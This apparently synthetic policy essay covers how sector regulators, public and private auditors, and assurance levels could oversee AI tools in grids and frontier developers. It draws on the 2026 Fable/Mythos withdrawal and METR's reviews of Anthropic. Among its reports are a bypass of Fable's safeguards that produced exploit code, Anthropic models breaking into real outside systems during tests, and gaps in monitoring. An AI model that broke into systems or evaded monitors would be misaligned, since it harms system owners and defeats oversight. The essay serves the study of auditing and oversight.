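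European regulators have a more direct say in the outcome. Under a 2017 EU regulation on grid emergencies, the national authority approves the list of high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them, unless national law already sets these. The grid tool would have to follow that list, which identifies the customers to protect but doesn't limit how often the tool may make mistakes.

Nuclear regulators have tighter control because an operator needs a licence for its plant and can't change the plant freely. In the US, the operator can make a change without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change meets a set of safety criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment will malfunction. An AI tool that searches maintenance records would normally meet the criteria. Software that could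 shut down a reactor, or fail to shut it down when needed, would be much more likely to need approval. The NRC would then review the change to that plant, but it doesn't issue a certificate for the AI model that a vendor could use at other plants.

To use ordinary commercial products in safety equipment, nuclear operators or their contractors identify the characteristics that the product needs for its safety function and verify each one by tests, inspections or audits of the supplier. This works for a valve, whose important characteristics include its material and the pressure it can withstand, but nobody could write a complete list of such characteristics for a general-purpose language model.

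American nuclear operators also audit suppliers jointly through NUPIC, which dates from 1989. One team visits the supplier, and the other operators use its report. Twenty utilities that depended on the same AI developer could do the same, but the developer would have to let the team in. A developer with millions of other customers can refuse more easily than a valve maker that sells mainly to nuclear plants.

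### A permit that can be narrowed: Waymo in California

US federal law does not require approval before a new car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, which they do not do under the UN rules for automated driving. California also requires a permit for driverless cars, and in November 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles used that permit to keep Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, off the state's freeways.

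Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for a year when it suspended them in May 2026, after several of its cars drove on stretches closed for construction. It began to bring them back on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). It also recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars entering highway work zones (ABC7 News, *10 freeway closure*).

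These measures did not prevent further incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280, and the DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the evidence as repeated entries into active work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. The DMV concluded that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told Inquisitr that the order covers testing as well as paid rides.

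Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Three of these areas (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) are outside California and therefore beyond the DMV's authority. The company kept its cars running on ordinary streets. It says that none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

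The DMV could act on the pattern of incidents without explaining why the software failed. Its order applied only to freeways, so people in San Francisco and Los Angeles kept most of the service. Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but an average over many millions of miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations, such as a closed lane with a police car in it. A regulator that could only approve or ban the whole service would have faced a much harder choice.

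Requiring a permit did not stop at least 13 cars from entering work zones before the DMV acted, and any of those cases could have led to the harm the DMV feared. Waymo itself had decided when its cars were ready to return in July. It now needs the DMV's agreement to use California's freeways again, so someone outside the company is more likely to look at the correction.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes updated rules that broaden reporting duties and add enforcement tools. The rules should help the DMV notice problems sooner. An energy regulator could use a similar power to limit a grid tool to mild disturbances, or to require the operator to shed load by hand during severe storms, until the vendor fixed a fault.

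This would be harder for grids for two reasons. First, robotaxis make mistakes in public, where other drivers film them, while a bad recommendation in a control room may be recorded only in a log. Second, Waymo both develops its driving software and runs the fleet, so one order reached the company that could fix the problem. An order to the grid operator would stop the tool, but the operator could not repair the developer's model, and perhaps the vendor could not either.

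### One model under several sectors

Suppose twenty utilities use the same general-purpose model in their disconnection tools, a bank uses it in its fraud software, and a hospital uses it in its bed-planning system. The developer releases a new version that misreads a table with an empty column once in every 1,000 uses.

The bank checks 100,000 payments a day, so it sees about 100 strange results on the first day, adds a filter and keeps using the system. The utilities together have 500 serious disturbances a year, so the same flaw would affect a control room about once every two years. The bank could have warned them, but no general rule requires it to, and its supervisor has no responsibility for grids. A utility may therefore first learn of the flaw during a blackout. The FDA wouldn't hear about the bed-planning system either, because that isn't a medical device.

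Each company remains responsible to its regulator for its own service. A utility that cuts off a hospital can't excuse itself by blaming the model, although it may be able to claim damages from the vendor. No regulator in this example is responsible for the combined risk.

The case for leaving decisions to sector regulators is still strong. Whether an error matters depends on how the tool is used. An energy regulator's engineers would notice if the tool spared the hospitals but shed too little load, which a general AI authority might miss. Sector regulators also have power over the company that can switch the tool off. If they order a utility to go back to automatic relays, the utility can do so without the developer's cooperation, wherever the developer is.

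Regulators should also differ in how much error they accept. The same new version of a model may be acceptable for planning hospital beds but not for deciding when to cut power to some customers to protect the grid. If a single approval covered every use, a standard strict enough for the grid control room would keep the model out of harmless uses, while one loose enough for office work would give the grid operator almost no information about whether the model was safe for the control room.

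The case against relying on these regulators is that they hardly see the developer. Bank guidance accepts that vendors may withhold code and data. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment, so even the most demanding regulators don't assume that they will see everything. Each regulator also sees only its own part of the market. The Federal Reserve advises a bank to consider how shared data or methods could make its models fail together, but one bank can't do this for the whole financial system, let alone for the power grid.

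There are partial exceptions. A 1962 law lets US bank regulators examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks, and the lead overseers under DORA can inspect critical suppliers. An EU energy regulator could get information about a model from the AI Office, if necessary through a market surveillance authority, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem with the model.

Regulators could find out which operators depend on the same model without examining its developer. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* includes a plan to mark which devices contain foundation models. An energy regulator could ask every operator which model and version its control-room tools use, and have operators report each unexplained error in a common format. The regulator would need only a form and a spreadsheet, not access to model weights. If regulators in other sectors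 did the same and shared the results, control-room operators could learn within days about a flaw that a bank had found.

For the grid, the energy regulator should therefore keep the decision on whether and when operators may use the tool, because it understands load shedding and can enforce its orders. It can also limit the damage from flaws it never detects. If the reports showed that all twenty utilities depended on one model, the regulator could require that no more than five depend on any one model, so that an error in one would affect at most a quarter of the control rooms at once. In the US this would probably need a new reliability standard, and some utilities would have to give up the tool they considered best. An error could still affect more than a quarter of the control rooms if the developers had trained their models on much the same data.

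## Should auditors be private, public or industry-run?

An energy regulator can order a utility to stop using the grid tool, but it rarely sees inside the company that trained the model. Somebody else has to examine that company, whether a government agency, a private firm under government supervision, or a body that AI companies run or pay for. The examiner doesn't also have to decide whether the model stays on the market, though people who argue about public and private auditors often treat the two jobs as one.

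### Three models and some bodies in between

**Government examiners** are public employees who test models themselves. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both test new models before release, by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Neither can block a release, so a developer could ignore their findings.

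**Private auditors under public oversight** sell their services to developers, but a public authority decides who may do the work and can revoke that permission. Financial auditors of listed companies already work this way. The closest equivalent for frontier AI, the licensed verifier proposed in the FRONTIER Act, doesn't exist yet.

**Industry-run bodies** answer to their member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members fund it. The Forum publishes recommended practices and helps members share information about threats, but it doesn't audit them. By contrast, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, inspects its members' plants and grades them. The utilities take the grades seriously, partly because one badly run plant could turn the public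 against all of them. But the institute keeps its reports confidential, and it works alongside a public regulator that can shut a plant down.

Two newer bodies fit none of these models neatly. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that evaluate AI, including non-profits such as METR that rely on donations, so assessors govern it rather than developers. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bans payment that depends on the result. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up with private investors, has proposed a standard that insurers can use to decide what coverage to offer. An insurer loses money if its standard is too lenient, which gives it a reason to be strict, but the policy limit caps its loss. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday risks of using AI than for the least predictable risks of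 developing it.

### The argument for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Hadfield and Clark go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), proposing that AI companies be required to buy regulation from a private regulator, which would set requirements for its clients as well as report on them. The government would decide what outcomes these regulators must achieve, license those that could achieve them, and suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed. The first version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), would allow both companies and non-profits to become regulators.

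Fathom is a non-profit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers and campaigns for it, so its praise for the FRONTIER Act is advocacy. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations. One of its staff co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper, as did employees of several organisations that assess AI companies. Those organisations would gain work if legislators adopted the paper's recommendations.

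The argument has four premises:

1. Governments lack the staff and speed to audit frontier developers.
2. Private assessors can supply both.
3. Competition between assessors improves their methods.
4. Public oversight keeps them honest.

### Do governments lack the staff and speed?

Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly when developers change how models work. CAISI's budget supports their view. It was $15 million a year when Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft of her bill, which would have authorised $100 million and higher pay for technical experts. If one specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, $15 million pays for 30 people to keep up with every frontier developer in the country.

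A public agency's small budget is a political choice, because a legislature that can make developers pay a private verifier could instead charge them a fee to fund public examiners, as the FDA does for many of its reviews. Supporters of private auditors could reply that a new government can cut an agency's budget within a year, while a legal duty to hire an auditor lasts until legislators repeal it.

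Events in the United States in June 2026 test this premise better than budgets do. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licence anyway without an existing statutory power or a new law.

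Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyberdefence. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

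The department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter in the meantime. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that the filter blocks over 99% of cases of the technique Amazon found, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

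### What June 2026 showed

Officials removed two of the world's most capable models from the market within hours, so they can act quickly when they want to. No private auditor has similar power. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could only have reported the problem and recommended a correction.

The government's technical capacity is harder to judge. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, discovered the weakness, and public accounts don't show whether government testers had looked for it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if its account is accurate, the government employed people who could judge the safeguards and may have consulted them only after acting. Public examiners may even be better than private ones on cyberattacks,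 because the NSA knows methods it wouldn't share with a commercial auditor.

The government did worst on due process. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor, and later reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. A published finding from an independent examiner would have helped outsiders decide whom to believe. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger.

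The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce regularly sends companies such private letters, mostly about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. Inside the United States, the export rules apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner, but a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, but wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure.

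The episode also changed what "voluntary" means. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in all but name. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours rapid innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June. Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it as of 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for American Progress warns that without public rules, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a new model and refuse the other's. It also accepts that a government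 may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

These events undermine the claim that governments are too slow to act, but they support the narrower claim that the US government was not ready to examine developers routinely. They also show that private auditing offers limited protection against arbitrary government action, because Commerce could have sent the same letter about a model with an excellent audit report. To prevent that, Congress would have to require a published threshold, written reasons, a chance to respond and court review.

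Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" shortly before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if the testing found unacceptable risks.

### Can private assessors do better?

Private firms can pay more than most public agencies and can bring together specialists from several organisations for one audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest partnerships between large professional firms and small AI evaluators, with university researchers working part-time. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan considers private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

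Europe's notified bodies for medical devices are mostly private, yet their own association expects bottlenecks when they start to assess AI. A private firm can hire quickly only if suitable people exist, and private auditors, public institutes and the developers themselves all recruit from the same small group. If a new verifier hires ten people from CAISI, the country has no more expertise than before. Many of these specialists also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical tasks.

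Private assessors have so far had little chance to show what they can do because their access to developers has been limited. A law could deepen access for private assessors and public examiners alike, so the current limits are a reason to change the law but not to prefer private firms. The better reason to prefer them is that several can work at once, with different methods, so one weak team or budget cut doesn't end all outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing limits how much power over AI any single institution holds.

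### Does competition improve the methods?

Fathom argues that legislators shouldn't write one testing method into law, because the technology changes faster than laws do. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

Competition could just as easily reward leniency. Suppose a strict verifier's recommendations would delay a model by a month, and the model will earn $200 million a month. The developer would save money by choosing a lenient verifier, even one that charged $50 million more. If enough developers did this, strict verifiers would have to relax their standards or close.

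Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would not compete on quality, because all of them would have to achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licences. This is convincing where the government can observe the outcomes. In banking, their example, it could set a minimum level of consumer access to credit and check the figures every quarter. It is much harder to judge verifiers by whether catastrophes occur. Suppose a lenient verifier allows the yearly chance of a catastrophe at its client to rise from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is still about 90%, so the verifier's record would probably look as good as a strict competitor's.

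*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of regulators and AI companies to study which rewards would keep private regulators alert. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward if they missed something they should have found. This gives them a reason to invest in better tests even when their clients are behaving well. If regulators instead earned a bounty for each unsafe practice they caught, vigilant ones would earn little, because companies learn to behave well when watched closely. Regulators would then have a reason to cut their effort, and companies would have a reason to take risks again.

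The government would still have to find out what a verifier had missed, and it could do this by planting flaws rather than waiting for an accident. Suppose officials hide 20 known weaknesses in a test version of a model, and one verifier finds 18 while another finds 11. The government would have a reason to question the second verifier's licence, and developers could no longer claim to have chosen it for its skill. This would work less well for dangers that nobody has thought of, since officials can't plant those.

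*Both eyes open* also raises the possibility that AI companies will buy successful private regulators. A licence could forbid such sales, but a start-up regulator whose founders hope to sell it to a client may be lenient long before any sale.

### Can the state oversee what it can't do itself?

A government that lacks the experts to audit developers may also lack the experts to judge the auditors. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough technical expertise to evaluate outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence has to be realistic.

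Overseeing auditors should still take fewer people than doing the audits. If ten developers each needed an audit that occupied 20 specialists for a year, a government that did all the audits would need 200 specialists, while one that repeated a tenth of the work to check its quality would need 20. CAISI could afford about 20 on its present budget, but it would have little left for anything else.

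A government will find it difficult to revoke a verifier's licence if there are few verifiers. If three share the market equally and the government closes one, a third of the audits stop until the other two can hire more staff, so officials may tolerate poor work from a firm they can't replace. Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a similar danger. The overseer, the verifiers and the developers would all hire from the same group of people, and an official who hopes to join a verifier may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, but in a field this small, that would also leave fewer qualified candidates.

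Critics also object that voters lose control when a verifier decides what "acceptable" safety means, because they can't vote it out as they could a government whose agency approves a dangerous model. Supporters can fairly reply that few voters have any influence over a classified NSA benchmark either. The objection is still a good reason for legislators to set the safety limit themselves and for a public authority to decide on any withdrawal. The verifier would then have the technical job of reporting whether a model stays within the limit.

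### An auditor of auditors

In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. It is a non-profit corporation rather than a government agency, so it can pay more than the civil service. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints its board and approves its rules and budget, and fees from listed companies and brokers fund it. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

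Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the following tasks:

- It would write standards for auditors of frontier developers, subject to the government's final approval.
- It would accredit auditors and inspect their work. One method would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions.
- It could revoke an accreditation, and fine an auditor or refer it to the authorities after a serious violation.
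- It could run a public website showing each developer's safety policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

The overseer would supervise the auditors, and the auditors would judge the developers. The overseer would not decide whether a model may stay on the market, so another law would have to grant that power. The proposal puts one more institution between politicians and auditors than the FRONTIER Act, under which a government official licenses verifiers directly. This could protect auditors from a president who wants a favourable or unfavourable report on a particular company, but it also makes it harder for voters to tell who is responsible when an audit fails.

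Brundage and colleagues want many board members to come from outside both AI development and auditing, to prevent capture by industry. They also suggest that several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single government controls the board. It would be difficult to give such a board legal powers in the United States. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had protected the PCAOB's members too strongly against removal, because the president must be able to control officials who enforce the law. A board that partly answered to foreign governments would probably fail the same test if it could fine American auditors. An international board could still write standards for each country's own body to enforce.

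The model is also politically vulnerable. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision didn't pass the Senate.

In the near term, Brundage and colleagues would rely on softer pressure. They want donors, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how many competent auditors exist and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The data on agreement would be especially useful, because nobody yet knows how often two competent AI auditors would agree.

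### Britain's plan for the wider market

The UK government's policy covers a much larger market than the handful of frontier developers, and relies less on legal powers. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance starts with individual assessors instead of licensing firms. A consortium is to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, which could later form the basis for professional certification or registration. The consortium is also to work out what information assessors need from their clients. The government has promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

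Under this policy, a grid vendor or its customer decides whether to hire an assessor, and which one. The energy regulator keeps its existing powers over the operator, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models separately. An assessor that ignores the code can stay in business, which is a serious weakness where buyers can't tell good work from bad. But competition is more likely to work in a market with hundreds of assessors and thousands of customers than among a few verifiers with five clients. A utility that buys an assessment for its own use also has reason to want a strict one, because it will suffer if the tool fails.

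| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who examines | Who can stop the model or its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | Officials, using a classified benchmark | Government testers, if the developer volunteers | The Commerce Department, if courts accept its use of export law |
| Regulatory market | The government sets outcomes and private regulators choose the methods | Licensed private regulators | Private regulators or the government, depending on the law |
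| Auditor of auditors | The overseer, with government approval | Accredited private auditors | A public authority, under a separate law |
| Industry-run body | Member companies | The members' own experts, if anybody | The developer |
| UK assurance market | Standards bodies, laws and the buyer's contract | Any assessor that the vendor or buyer hires | The buyer, or the sector's regulator |

An order to withdraw a model also affects every service that depends on it. The letter of 12 June gave Anthropic's customers almost no warning. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly any control room can have relied on it, but a similar order against an older model could disable many grid tools during a storm. A law on withdrawals could require the authority to consult energy and health regulators first, and let essential services keep using the model for a few days if their own use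 wasn't the danger. But in an emergency, the authority might have to skip both steps.

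## How much an assessment proves, and for how long

Two auditors can both report finding nothing wrong at the grid vendor, even if one spent an afternoon asking questions and the other spent three months rerunning the vendor's tests. A utility that reads only their conclusions can't tell which audit deserves more trust, or whether either conclusion still applies to the version of the system now running in its control room.

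### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, based on how much evidence they collect. For **reasonable assurance**, the level given by audits of yearly accounts, an auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely. The report then states that, in the auditor's opinion, the company complied in all material respects. **Limited assurance** takes much less work, mostly asking managers questions and checking that the figures look plausible. The auditor reports only that nothing came up to suggest that the company had failed to comply. Half-year accounts often get this lighter review. An international standard, ISAE 3000, extends both levels to other subjects, such as a company's carbon emissions, so an auditor could use them for AI.

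Both levels describe the auditor's work and not the company's performance. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a vendor broke its own rules.

The difference matters most when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose one vendor in five has a serious fault in its testing, and that a limited review would find the fault 30% of the time and a full audit 90% of the time. After a clean limited review, there is still about a 15% chance that the vendor has the fault. After a clean full audit, the chance is about 2%.

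Those figures hold only if the vendor isn't hiding anything. A vendor that chooses which records to show could leave out the bad ones and pass both. Financial auditors guard against this by checking with outsiders, for example by asking a company's bank to confirm its balance. An auditor of a frontier developer has no such outsider to ask, because the test logs, the training records and the model itself all come from the developer.

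### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues rank audits largely by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their scale starts with short audits of one system and ends with continuous checks that would work even if the company were lying.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What it can rule out | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Short, with a fixed end | Tests of one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Some errors in that system, but not deception | Yes |
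| AAL-2 | Months | More non-public information, fewer statements taken on trust, and a review of risks across the company | Errors in systems and in company practice, but deception only in part | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Longer, but untested | All relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions | Most errors and more kinds of deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty | Deception large enough to change the conclusion | No |

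Brundage and colleagues, who published the scale in January 2026, recommend its lowest level, AAL-1, as the baseline for frontier developers. They also call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, so most outside assessments at the time probably fell short of it.

An example with computing power shows why AAL-4 is so difficult. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips and can show what 90,000 of them did last quarter. If each of the other 10,000 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, together they performed about 3 × 10²⁵, three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. To rule out a secret model, an auditor would have to account for nearly every chip, using records that the developer could not have altered.

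An auditor can give different claims different levels of assurance. After an AAL-1 audit of the grid vendor, the auditor might give reasonable assurance that a named version passed 500 replays, but only limited assurance that the vendor tests every version this way. A single label on the report's cover would hide this difference.

### What access adds

| Access | What an assessor can check | What remains hidden |
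|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | How the model or product answers chosen inputs | Why it answers that way, and whether a filter stepped in |
| Partial internal access, such as usage logs or a version without filters | Whether safe behaviour comes from the model or from its filters, and what goes wrong in real use | The training data and the developer's other models |
| Full internal access, including weights and training data | Whether the model saw the test questions in training, and how it behaves after the assessor modifies it | Why managers accepted a risk |
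| Documents | What the company decided and which tests it recorded | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Staff interviews | How people work in practice, and whether their warnings reached anyone | Whatever staff don't know or won't mention |

It is much easier to establish by querying a model that it can do something than that it can't. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release, mostly through the interface that programmers use. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because too few of its tasks were hard enough. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information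 from Anthropic.

Documents and interviews can supply some of that information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received existing internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The material included a draft critique of the report by one of Anthropic's teams. An internal critique is especially useful because insiders know where to look for weaknesses.

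Preparing material for an outsider can also uncover problems before the assessor reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The next month, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

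Developers worry that deep access will expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. The full audit report could go to the board and sometimes to a regulator, with a redacted version for the public.

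The worry about security is reasonable, since an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

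### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one it had not released. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low. It had previously called this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument for the current rating has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

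METR reviewed that section in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. In accounting terms, the review was closer to limited than to reasonable assurance, because the reviewers examined an argument that Anthropic had written about itself.

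Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues became more concerned after reading examples that appear only in the internal version, and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a list of gaps in its monitoring would help anybody trying to evade it. But people who read only the public version would have more confidence in the monitoring than the reviewers who saw the withheld evidence.

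### Agreeing with a conclusion without endorsing the case for it

An inspector can agree that a rusty bridge is safe this week because the owner has closed it to lorries, and still consider the owner's strength calculations worthless. Jurkovic and colleagues took a similar position, and METR had taken an even clearer one earlier, in May 2026.

In that earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's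 own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

After either review, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that outside experts agreed with its conclusion. A grid operator that reads such an announcement should also ask whether the experts thought the company's evidence was good enough.

How long a finding of low risk lasts depends on why the risk is low. If the risk is low because monitoring works, the finding may hold for several new models. If it is low because models are not yet capable enough, the next model could invalidate it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study from November 2026, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An assessor may therefore not notice when a finding based on limited capabilities no longer holds.

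Deeper access again changed what assessors found. On 5 November METR published two documents from a "high-access" assessment, for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

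According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. The public therefore could not check that evidence, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

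Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works on METR's investigations but writes here in a personal capacity. In her view, AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders need facts more than verdicts. Publishing evidence also lets other scientists judge the assessor, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts that some trade secrets must be left out, but an assessor could still state whether each missing item made the risk look higher or lower, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

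### Pilot assessments inside companies

Some assessments in 2026 came closer to an audit of a whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that had a one-month assessment window. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would start to operate outside their developers' control. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover more, including misuse by customers, theft of models and social harms such as addiction to AI.

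Anthropic then gave six METR employees longer-term access inside the company, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes as "employee-like". The six have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

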